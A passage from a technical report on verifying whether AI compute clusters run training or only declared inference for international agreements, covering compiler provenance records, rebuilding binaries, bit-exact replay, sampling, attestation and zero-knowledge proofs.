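- the seven ONNX layers behind the fused layer, namely a convolution, a ReLU, a pooling layer and four conversions between number formats

The inspector can use this entry to trace the fused layer back to each original layer without knowing TensorRT's naming rules. The weights are constants and all seven layers are forward operations, which is consistent with inference.

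The inspector shows less about some engines, even at the detailed setting. If the owner allows input sizes to vary, it prints −1 for each variable dimension. NVIDIA's *Engine Inspector*, in the TensorRT 10 documentation, also warns that the tool doesn't yet show the layers inside some parts of the network. The version 11 documentation no longer has this warning.

### Where the chain breaks

Even when all the records are available, the compiler may have lost some information while rewriting the graph. torch-spyre's *Provenance Audit* (2026) followed a small network through PyTorch 2.11 to see where this happens. The network's three lines of code define two layers with a ReLU between them. PyTorch expanded these lines into seven operators, which the compiler turned into two kernels for the Spyre chip.

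Only three of the seven operators kept their source lines: the ReLU and two operators that rearrange the weights. The other four came from PyTorch splitting each layer's `addmm` operator into a matrix multiplication and the addition of a bias, and they kept only the name `addmm`. The compiler could still find a line for each multiplication, which it had grouped with an operator that kept one, but not for the additions.

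A reader with only the second kernel's comment could mistake a simple addition for a matrix multiplication. The comment has an empty list of source nodes and names `addmm` as the original operator, but torch-spyre's measurements show that this kernel only adds the second layer's bias. Both matrix multiplications are in the first kernel.

The final instructions for the Spyre chip contain no source information, but that loss is specific to the torch-spyre software. The earlier loss happened before the Spyre-specific steps, so it could also happen on a GPU, although the audit didn't test one. In the normal compilation the audit used, only three of the seven operators have a history of the changes that produced them. With provenance tracking on, all seven do.

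A backward pass could still be identifiable after either loss. PyTorch compiles the backward graph separately, so a kernel in that graph's file belongs to the backward pass even if its source line is missing. The kernel's layer would be harder to identify.

PyTorch's *Track exact origin_node on best effort basis* explains that when a fused kernel had several outputs, it was hard to tell which operator each came from, because the compiler kept the kernel's operators in a single unordered set. The change added a more exact link, but only where this was easy.

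Custom operators can leave larger gaps. In vLLM, some Triton kernels run inside custom operators and don't appear in PyTorch's graphs, so a provenance record can link them only to the custom operator's name. Owners can sometimes avoid this, as *PyTorch Triton Kernel Transparent Tracing and Compilation* shows, by registering a Triton kernel so that PyTorch can trace inside the operator. An inspection agreement could require this registration, but it wouldn't help with kernels written in CUDA C++.

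Vendor libraries are often closed source. In *Where is bmm source code?*, a user compiled a matrix multiplication and couldn't find its generated code. The reply said PyTorch had probably passed the work to cuBLAS. In *Kernel call stack*, another user couldn't tell which function had launched a cuDNN kernel. Nsight Systems can record the chain of calls that led to a launch, but this slows the program. AMD publishes the source of many of its libraries, and AMD's *Find kernel sources with Magpie* describes a tool that uses patterns in kernel names to find the right repository.

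For an inspector trying to determine whether a workload is training, a closed library is less of an obstacle than a custom operator. The wrapper code shows that the program called a matrix multiplication and which tensors it used. If the inspector also has the tensors' shapes, they can recognize a weight gradient without knowing how cuBLAS computed it.

The most common gap may be that nobody turned the records on. An inspector who asks about a job that ran last month may find only the compile cache, if it still exists. Some companies may have part of the record in their logs. PyTorch's *Start recording inductor provenance to dynamo compile logging* added the source lines for each kernel to one of PyTorch's logs, but did not settle whether to add the node mappings too.

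### What the records disclose

Companies may regard a model's design as a trade secret, and most of these records reveal a large part of it. The table assumes that the owner provides each record unedited.

| Record | Layer sizes | Architecture | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PyTorch mapping file alone** | Mostly hidden | Partly visible from operator names | Shows a backward pass, but few details |
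| **PyTorch graphs and generated code** | Exact | Almost complete, except inside custom operators | Includes the loss and optimizer if the owner compiled them |
| **PyTorch compile cache** | Approximate for each kernel, exact in the wrapper code | Mostly visible | Includes the loss and optimizer if the owner compiled them |
| **HLO text** | Exact | Almost complete | Can include the loss, the optimizer and its constants |
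| **TensorRT inspector, default** | Hidden | Partly visible from layer names | Not included |
| **TensorRT inspector, detailed** | Exact unless they vary | Almost complete | Not included |

The convolution in NVIDIA's example has the sizes of the usual first layer of a ResNet, so a specialist could guess the type of model from that entry alone. The records can also reveal how a company runs its service. NVIDIA's *Migrating IEngineInspector Usage from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* shows that the newer output lists the smallest, typical and largest input the engine accepts. An older version of PyTorch's source code has a log of kernel timings that records the model and number of GPUs.

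The records generally don't include the values of trained weights, though XLA's snapshots do. When the same PyTorch code saves a compilation's inputs for debugging, it keeps each tensor's shape and number format, then fills in random values when an engineer loads the file.

An owner could offer an edited extract instead, with one row per kernel launch giving the phase, the operator and the shapes, but with letters in place of the sizes. The weight gradient in the sine example would become

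(P × N) by (N × M) → P × M

where N is the number of examples and the weights are P by M. An inspector could see that the multiplication sums over the examples and produces a result the size of the weights, without learning that P is 1,024 or M is 4,096. The trace's grid sizes might still allow a rough estimate, so the owner would have to remove those too or accept the leak. If the agreement allowed small LoRA adapters but not full training, the extract would also need the actual sizes of the trained matrices.

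Such an extract would work well if the owner admits to training, because a few rows are enough to explain the relevant kernels. It is less useful if the owner claims to have run only inference, since the owner could make a training job look like inference by leaving out the backward graph. The inspector would have to insist on a row for every kernel in the trace, including library and hand-written ones, and ask about any kernel without a row.

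Editing also makes false labels harder to detect. In a complete graph, the output of each operator has to fit the input of the next, and the sizes have to agree with the grids and durations in the trace. An extract with letters allows only some of these checks. As a compromise, the inspector's software could make the extract from the complete files at the owner's site. The complete files would stay there, and the owner would not choose the rows or labels.

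## Whether inspectors would need source code, and how they could check it

An inspector who only needs to know whether a cluster was training may not need its source code, since the trace or a power measurement may be enough. Source code becomes important when an agreement permits only certain programs, because the inspector must check that a declared program ran and that nothing else did.

### Five levels of access

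Each level of access in the table includes the ones above it.

| Access | Was it training? | Which model? | Only the declared code? | What the owner exposes | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace alone** | Often, if large kernels have their own entries | Perhaps a known architecture | No | Kernel names and times | The owner's machine and profiler |
| **Trace with shapes** | Usually, except for megakernels and replayed graphs | Layer sizes | No | The model's dimensions | The host software as well |
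| **Intermediate graph** | Yes, for the program in the graph | The architecture | No | Most of the model's design | The owner's word that the graph belongs to the trace |
| **Source code and build settings** | Yes, for the declared program | The architecture | Partly, if the binaries match and the trace is complete | Engineering secrets | The compiler, the vendor's libraries and the copies of the loaded binaries |
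| **Sampled re-execution** | Yes, for the sampled work | The exact weights | Only if the inspector can account for the rest of the GPU's time | Weights and data, possibly only to a sealed machine | The machine that repeats the work and the record of inputs and outputs |

Source code doesn't fully identify a model, because two versions of a language model with different fine-tuning can have the same code, graph, shapes and kernels and differ only in their weights. To tell them apart, the inspector needs a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes) or outputs that only one version would produce.

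Whether the GPU ran undeclared code is the hardest question to answer, because re-execution shows that a program produces the declared output but not that the GPU did nothing else. Baker and colleagues therefore combine re-execution with compute accounting, which compares the total work a cluster did with the sum of its declared jobs. Power readings alone leave a wide margin of error in that total.

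An owner could grant the deeper levels without letting a person read the code. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on a small cluster that both sides have secured, or with Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that keeps a program's data encrypted while it runs. They describe three kinds of examiner. Fixed software tests reveal little, but their designers have to anticipate every case. Human auditors can follow up on surprises but learn secrets in the process. AI auditors could also follow up, and the parties could wipe their memory afterwards, but when the paper appeared in 2025, it was unclear whether such systems would be reliable enough.

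### Rebuilding a declared program

Suppose an owner declares that a cluster runs one inference server, compiled with `torch.compile`. An inspector with the source code could check the claim in six steps:

1. **Fix the declaration.** The owner gives the inspector a hash of the source code, the build settings and a list of software versions, so that nobody can change them later.
2. **Copy the loaded binaries.** NVIDIA's profiling interface can pass a tool a copy of each piece of GPU code as the program loads it.
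3. **Rebuild.** The inspector compiles the declared code with the same settings on a separate machine.
4. **Compare.** The inspector looks for each loaded function among the rebuilt ones and compares their machine instructions.
5. **Match the launches.** Every kernel in the trace should correspond to one of these functions, in an order that the declared program could produce.
6. **Repeat sampled work.** The inspector runs some of the recorded inputs through the rebuilt program and compares the outputs.

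Kernel names hardly matter in this procedure. A kernel called `triton_` can match its rebuilt copy as well as one with a descriptive name.

In the second step, the copies come from software on the owner's machine. Baker and colleagues consider network taps instead, which would record a random sample of the data entering and leaving the AI chips, including kernels. A tap on a single chip would have to handle terabytes per second. Taps between servers are easier to build because they would handle around 100 gigabytes per second, but they would normally miss a kernel that a host compiles and loads within its own server.

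Baker and colleagues call matching kernels to the declared high-level code "an unsolved problem", even when an inspector has all the kernels. They outline two approaches. In the top-down approach, the inspector rebuilds the declared code to find which kernels it should produce, possibly with a compiler that both sides trust. In the bottom-up approach, the inspector tries to reconstruct the code from the kernels. No published study appears to have tested the top-down approach from start to finish on a compiled AI workload.

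### Why an honest rebuild may not match

**Autotuning** may choose different kernels on the inspector's machine, as it can between two builds of a TensorRT engine. The owner can solve this by saving the choices in the declaration, so that the inspector can rebuild with them instead of repeating the search. For Helion, this could also save a day's work.

**The graphics driver** can also compile code. Some CUDA programs contain kernels in PTX, an intermediate assembly language, and the driver translates them into machine instructions when the program loads. The resulting instructions depend on the driver version, which isn't part of the source code. Triton normally does this translation itself, so the problem is smaller for TorchInductor's kernels. For other programs, the inspector could install the same driver or compare the PTX instead.

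**New tensor shapes** are harder to handle because they make the set of binaries depend on the server's history. By default, `torch.compile` first compiles for the exact shapes it receives. If a size later changes, it usually compiles a second version that treats that size as variable. A server that receives a prompt of 512 tokens and then one of 700 can end up with a kernel specialized for 512 and a general one. If the prompts arrive in the opposite order, the specialized kernel is for 700. To rebuild the same set of binaries, the inspector needs the shapes in the order they arrived. The owner could remove this dependence on history by running a fixed list of shapes whenever the server starts and forbidding later compilation.

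An inspector can't rebuild a closed library such as cuBLAS, but can compare the owner's copy with the file NVIDIA distributes to check that the owner hasn't altered it. This requires trusting NVIDIA, which one side may be unwilling to do in an agreement between the United States and China.

Some differences between binaries don't affect the computation. For example, a binary can contain the path of the folder where its source file was stored, so a hash of the whole binary may change when the machine instructions haven't. The comparison should cover only the instructions and the constants they use.

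With these precautions, most of the generated kernels in an ordinary compiled program should be reproducible, though this is a prediction based on how the compilers work. The proportion matters because if 50 of 1,000 kernels fail to match in every honest inspection, inspectors will learn to ignore mismatches and could miss an undeclared kernel among them.

### What a matching binary leaves open

An inspector learns less from a binary match for a megakernel than for an ordinary kernel. The Llama and Cohere megakernels both read a list of tasks, so part of the program is data. The same binary could carry out a different series of operations with a different list, so the inspector would have to copy and check the list too. A CUDA graph creates a similar problem, because the binaries don't show the order in which the graph launches the kernels.

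Ordinary programs can also hide instructions in their data. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the model's weights with precomputed values stored in its training data. This code would match its declaration and reproduce its declared output without training the model.

They suggest requiring training code to have a fixed structure. One function computes the loss L from the weights W and a batch of data, another computes the gradient g, and a third updates the weights using only gradients:

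gᵢ = ∇L(Wᵢ)

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

The update rule u has to be short, so it can't contain a set of precomputed weights. The inspector runs the functions separately and can replace the gradient function with a trusted one to see whether the result changes.

Compilation can undo this separation. XLA can compile all three functions into one program, and the fused Triton kernel described earlier updates the weights without storing the gradient. Baker and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest that owners may have to submit two versions of their code, one divided for checking and one that runs at the original speed. The inspector would check that both give sufficiently similar results. The results may not be identical, because fusion can change how numbers are rounded.

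### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers round after most additions, so the same numbers can give different totals in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

A matrix multiplication on a GPU may add thousands of products for each entry, and kernels with different tile sizes add them in different orders, which can change the rounding. If the inspector's result differs slightly from the owner's, the cause could be rounding or a small undeclared change to the program. Inspectors who accept approximate matches therefore leave some room for cheating.

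One response is to make everyone run floating-point operations in the same order. *Verde* (2025) describes a protocol for settling disputes about machine-learning computations and a library, RepOps, that fixes this order across all hardware. An owner who used such a library would have to give up at least some of the kernels that a graph compiler chose for speed.

### Exact replay of inference

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that inference can often be repeated exactly without replacing the owner's kernels. He ran language models in unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library on several NVIDIA GPUs, without turning on settings that enforce repeatable results. On the same hardware and software, repeated runs usually agreed in every bit. Runs on different cards of the same GPU model also agreed.

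The exceptions came from atomic additions, in which many threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Qwen 3 8B gave repeatable results with one kernel for reading its compressed weights but not with another, whose source code contains these additions. Atomic additions were the only source of true randomness in the experiments, and Cankaya notes that they have become rare in inference software.

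To repeat a computation exactly, the inspector needs five pieces of information:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format the server used
- how the server divided the model between GPUs
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size in each forward pass

The first four rarely change while a server is running. The batch size can change at every step, but recording it takes only one integer per pass. If the server mixes prompt processing and token generation in one pass, the owner also has to record each request's stage and length.

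Changing the CUDA version can alter the model's internal results. Moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed them by 1 to 5% because NVIDIA's library selected different kernels, but moving from 12.8 to 12.9 on an A100 changed nothing.

Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. For Qwen3-4B, the emulator's results for the feed-forward part of a layer exactly matched those of four GPU models. For the attention part, it matched all 71 million numbers compared at a length of 4,000 tokens. An inspector could therefore check a result without owning the same GPU.

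Cankaya was able to emulate much of the closed cuBLAS library by using one of NVIDIA's own interfaces to list which kernel it uses for each matrix shape, then working out the order in which those kernels add numbers. The main exception was a family of kernels with names beginning `nvjet`, which cuBLAS sometimes used on Hopper GPUs such as the H100 for sequences shorter than 250 tokens. Their results were repeatable, but the emulator couldn't reproduce them.

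### How many samples an inspector needs

If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are, which makes sampling attractive for large clusters. Cankaya estimates that, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, three server processors could do the arithmetic for 3,200 typical requests in a day. Emulating the rounding would take at least ten times as much computation.

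This calculation treats the 3,200 requests as independent samples, although they come from 50 batches of 64. If an owner falsified one whole batch in every 1,000, the inspector's probability of sampling a falsified batch would fall to about 5%. Sampling single requests from many different batches doesn't fully solve this, since exact replay may require running a batch of the same size each time.

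Rounding can also expose undeclared work. If a server secretly adds its own request to a batch of seven, the batch size becomes eight, which may change which kernels run and therefore the last digits of the other seven answers. Cankaya found that batch size affected the results this way, while the content of the other requests never did. The check can miss added requests, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size stopped making any difference when the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

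### Exact replay of a compiled server

The main finding of Cankaya's paper should also apply to compiled kernels, because a fixed binary without atomic additions adds numbers in a fixed order, whether a person or a compiler wrote the kernel. The paper doesn't compare eager and compiled runs, though. Two servers with identical software versions can have different autotuned kernels, which may round differently, so the owner may also need to save the autotuning choices or the binaries themselves.

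The emulator would need more work to handle a compiled server. It imitates PyTorch's standard kernel for the sum in RMSNorm, including details that change between PyTorch versions. TorchInductor replaces that kernel with a generated one that can add in a different order. The emulator would therefore have to model the order of addition in each generated reduction, though that order can be read from the compiler's own code.

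If the inspector has the same model of GPU, they could run the owner's saved binaries instead of using emulation, without needing source code or kernel names. If the outputs match, the inspector knows that those binaries, weights and inputs produce the recorded answers. A person or a program would still have to examine the code to find out whether it also does something the agreement forbids.

### Why training is harder to replay

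Cankaya tested only inference. In training, the weight gradient is summed over the whole batch, which helps to identify it but also makes it harder to repeat. A GPU often divides the tokens among many blocks of threads, and atomic additions are a convenient way to combine their results. Some versions of FlashAttention-3's backward pass use them, as do some fused kernels for the backward pass of normalization. Programmers can choose repeatable alternatives, and Cankaya cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that developers of large models already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to debug.

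The most detailed objection comes from a commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, Cankaya's proposal on the online forum LessWrong. The commenter argues that exact replay has to hold for the framework, the libraries, the communication between GPUs, the compiler's autotuning, every custom kernel and the whole data pipeline. "One nondeterministic component anywhere breaks it," the commenter writes, and any software update could break replay without warning. Honest and dishonest owners alike would have to either freeze their software or keep testing it.

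Cankaya replied that repeatable results were already normal for inference. The commenter accepted this but maintained that training was harder, partly because each step depends on the weights from the previous step, so checking a sample would take a lot of computation. Cankaya also calls the two kinds of verification "different beasts" and suggests starting with inference.

The objection about sampling is too strong if the owner saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state during training. Baker and colleagues propose choosing two neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeating only the training between them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights and Adam's two running averages take up

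3 × 4 bytes × 8 billion = 96 GB

per checkpoint with 32-bit numbers. If the owner saves one every 1,000 steps and each step takes 110 milliseconds, like the fused Llama step described earlier, the inspector can repeat a segment in under two minutes. In a much larger run, each step may occupy thousands of GPUs, so the inspector would need a large cluster or a lot of time.

Sampling segments can miss a record made by joining parts of different training runs, since the joins are rare. Baker and colleagues suggest also running tests that need little compute on every segment. One such test checks whether the model has memorized its most recent training data better than other data, as models normally do.

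In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the company that trains the model logs its rounding decisions and shares the log with an auditor, who repeats the training and compares the stored weights. The auditor also receives the data, the architecture and the random numbers. The method doesn't require identical hardware, but the company has to produce the log during training, so it wouldn't help with a job that finished without one.

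The commenter's warning about autotuning and custom kernels seems right for compiled training. A company would need to preserve each generated kernel, and both versions of its compiler if it updates the compiler mid-run. That looks manageable for one carefully recorded training run, but nobody appears to have shown that it works across a large number of runs.

### Reading the binaries

If the owner refuses to provide source code, an inspector could try to recover the program from its binaries. NVIDIA supplies tools that turn a GPU binary into a list of machine instructions, but it publishes little about what those instructions do. Researchers who needed to write A100 machine code for a security system called SAGE had to work out the instruction format themselves.

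A decompiler goes further and reconstructs something like the original program. Some decompilers recover whole neural networks from models compiled for ordinary x86 processors. No one appears to have published one for the GPU kernels that TorchInductor or XLA generates.

An inspector looking for training might not need a full decompiler. The instructions of a weight-gradient kernel show its loop over the tokens and the matrix arithmetic inside it, although the host often supplies the number of iterations as an argument at launch. An analyst with the binary, the grid size and the launch arguments could probably identify the large multiplications. Doing so for hundreds of kernels would be slow, and a megakernel would combine them all in one function.

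### Checking that a kernel matches the graph

An inspector who has the intermediate graph could instead check whether a kernel computes what the graph specifies. No method can decide this for every possible program, but generated kernels consist mostly of fixed loops over tensors, so a proof may be feasible for many of them. The proof would have to ignore rounding, because the compiler may reorder sums, which can change the rounding.

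Testing on real or random inputs is easier than proving equivalence. Baker and colleagues would re-run a random sample of kernels this way to check that the instructions do what the inspector thinks they do.

For matrix multiplications, the inspector doesn't even have to repeat the whole calculation. Suppose a kernel claims that C = XᵀG, with the sizes from the weight gradient in AMD's transformer block. Freivalds' algorithm picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and checks whether

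Xᵀ(Gr) = Cr

The three products with vectors need about 0.7 billion operations, whereas the full multiplication needs 1.1 trillion. If C is wrong, one random vector reveals it at least half the time in exact arithmetic. Checking with twenty vectors would miss an error less than once in a million and take 1.3% of the operations of the full multiplication. On a GPU, the inspector has to allow a small difference for rounding, so a very small error might pass.

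Such a test can't rule out a kernel that behaves differently for one special input. Baker and colleagues point out that the inspector only needs to check whether hidden behaviour occurred often in the work that was actually done, which is easier than finding every possible backdoor. The inspector can therefore sample from the recorded inputs.

Equivalence checks work well for fused kernels because they compare the result of the whole group of operators and don't depend on names. But they require a correct graph, and they don't cover launches that the owner left out of the trace.

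### Checking a kernel as it runs

Attestation is evidence from a machine about what software it is running. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes an attestation method for NVIDIA's A100 that doesn't need special security hardware on the GPU. A verifier program runs in a protected area of the host's processor and sends the GPU a random challenge. A function on the GPU then computes a checksum over its own code, starting from that challenge.

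The verifier checks the checksum and how long the GPU took to compute it. The checksum function occupies all of the GPU's processors and as many registers as possible, so an attacker who adds instructions has to move data into slower memory. Data in a register is available after about 4 cycles and data in this memory after about 30, so the delay is noticeable. If the checksum is correct and on time, the verifier and the GPU establish a shared secret key. From then on, the GPU accepts only commands and kernels authenticated with that key.

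SAGE would work equally well for generated and hand-written kernels, since it would protect both as code. It shows only that a particular kernel ran unchanged, so the inspector still needs to know what the kernel does. With `torch.compile`, the verifier would also have to approve new kernels whenever the program recompiled.

A larger problem is that Ivanov and colleagues designed SAGE to protect a user from a remote attacker. They assume that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed, and that the hardware and firmware are trustworthy. In an inspection, the owner controls the machine and might be able to make the GPU run faster than declared, which could leave time for extra instructions.

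*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks a kernel's behaviour instead of its code. It first runs a trusted kernel and records readings from the GPU's performance counters, such as the number of instructions and memory accesses. Later runs should give similar readings. The program launches a tiny marker kernel before and after each kernel of interest to show the monitor where it starts and ends. The markers can also give the monitor the expected input size.

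The researchers tested the software on two NVIDIA GPUs against four kinds of attack, including memory corruption and deliberate slowdowns. Under controlled conditions, it detected up to 100% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate as low as 0%. It has trouble with short kernels because existing counters can't be read often enough. The researchers also designed a hardware version, which they estimate would slow programs by 4.6% on average.

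An inspector could use ShadowScope to supplement rebuilding, by running the rebuilt kernels on a trusted machine, recording their counters and comparing these with the owner's. A different autotuned version of a kernel could raise a false alarm, so each version would need its own reference. ShadowScope also assumes that the counter readings can be trusted and that the attacker is an ordinary user of the GPU, but an inspector has to consider that the owner might alter the readings.

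### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner prove a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. The statement might be that a model with a particular hash produces a particular answer to a particular prompt. The inspector could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the owner's computer. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya treats such proofs as a second option in case they come to require little enough computation.

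Zero-knowledge proofs still take much longer to compute than the work they verify. The overview cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a forward pass on 2,048 tokens for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The forward pass itself needs about 53 trillion operations, which an A100 could do in roughly a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long. Proving only a random sample of passes could still be practical. If one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,000 such passes would have a 95% chance of including a false one. Proving that sample would take about 28 days on one A100, or one day on 28 of them.

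Proving training would take much more computation. A training step does about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, and the proof would also have to cover the optimizer and show that each step starts with the weights from the previous one. If proving time grew in proportion to the arithmetic, proving one step on 4 million tokens would take a single A100 about 54 days. Better methods may reduce this, but the estimate suggests that proving a complete training run is far beyond what zkLLM has demonstrated.

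Fusion doesn't affect such a proof, because the proof covers the model's mathematics and not the kernels that compute it. For the same reason, the proof can't show an inspector which kernels the GPU launched or whether the GPU also did something else. These proofs use integers, so their results differ slightly from those of a real server. Reproducing the server's exact rounding inside a proof remains an open problem, and for a compiled server the proof would also have to reproduce the rounding order of every generated reduction. Most current systems also require the model's architecture to be public.

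### Declarations or coarse measurements

Researchers disagree about how much of this access an agreement should seek. Baker et al. and Cankaya's system overview both start from the owner's declarations and look for evidence to check them against. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) has a similar aim, and proposes narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified centre for confidential checks. It concludes that verifying rules on data-centre AI could be possible within a few years if states make a serious effort.

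Cankaya's argument for detailed evidence is that coarse facts, such as the share of computing time spent on training, say little about many rules that states might want. They can't show whether a company ran only approved models or whether it used one for a forbidden purpose. The proposed system would therefore capture enough to identify every forward pass:

1. Taps on the network links into a group of servers compute hashes of all the traffic. Only the hashes go to the inspector.
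2. The owner keeps the traffic itself and a list of which jobs produced it.
3. The inspector picks some hashes at random. The owner supplies the matching data to a sealed room in the same data centre.
4. Computers that the different parties trust repeat the work there and compare their results. Normally, they report only whether the check succeeded.

The computer that repeats the work doesn't receive the owner's claimed answer, so it can't copy the answer. For inference, a tapped group could be as small as a few hundred chips. Training would require a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster links between servers.

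Compilation adds work to Baker and colleagues' analysis of captured kernels, because each generated kernel must be linked to declared code. Cankaya's taps record what enters and leaves the servers, so the inspector doesn't have to interpret individual kernels, and fusion matters only if it changes the rounding. But the traffic wouldn't directly reveal extra work that a kernel could do if the result stays inside the servers. Cankaya would look for such work by comparing the declared jobs with the hardware's capacity and using timed challenges to check what is in memory.

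The sensor classifiers and current probes described earlier are meant to work without access to code. Renaming kernels doesn't affect them, though fusing kernels can still change the readings. An owner might be much more willing to accept a probe around a power cable than to share source code, and inspectors could install one before anyone solves the kernel-matching problem. With these methods, inspectors can identify the type of workload but can't tell one permitted model from another.

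Another commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* argues for starting with data that cloud providers already collect. A classifier would label each job as training, inference or potentially training. The "potentially training" label would trigger an inspection but would not count as proof. The commenter would make this classification the main early-warning system, while Baker and colleagues regard it as a supplement to stronger methods.

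False alarms are a problem for both approaches. The commenter who objected to exact replay warns that a cheating owner could hide among false alarms until inspectors stopped taking warnings seriously. In a large cluster, the sensor classifier alone could produce hundreds of false alarms. Rebuilding and replay could settle many of those cases, but only if the owner had saved the binaries, autotuning choices and batch sizes before the warning.
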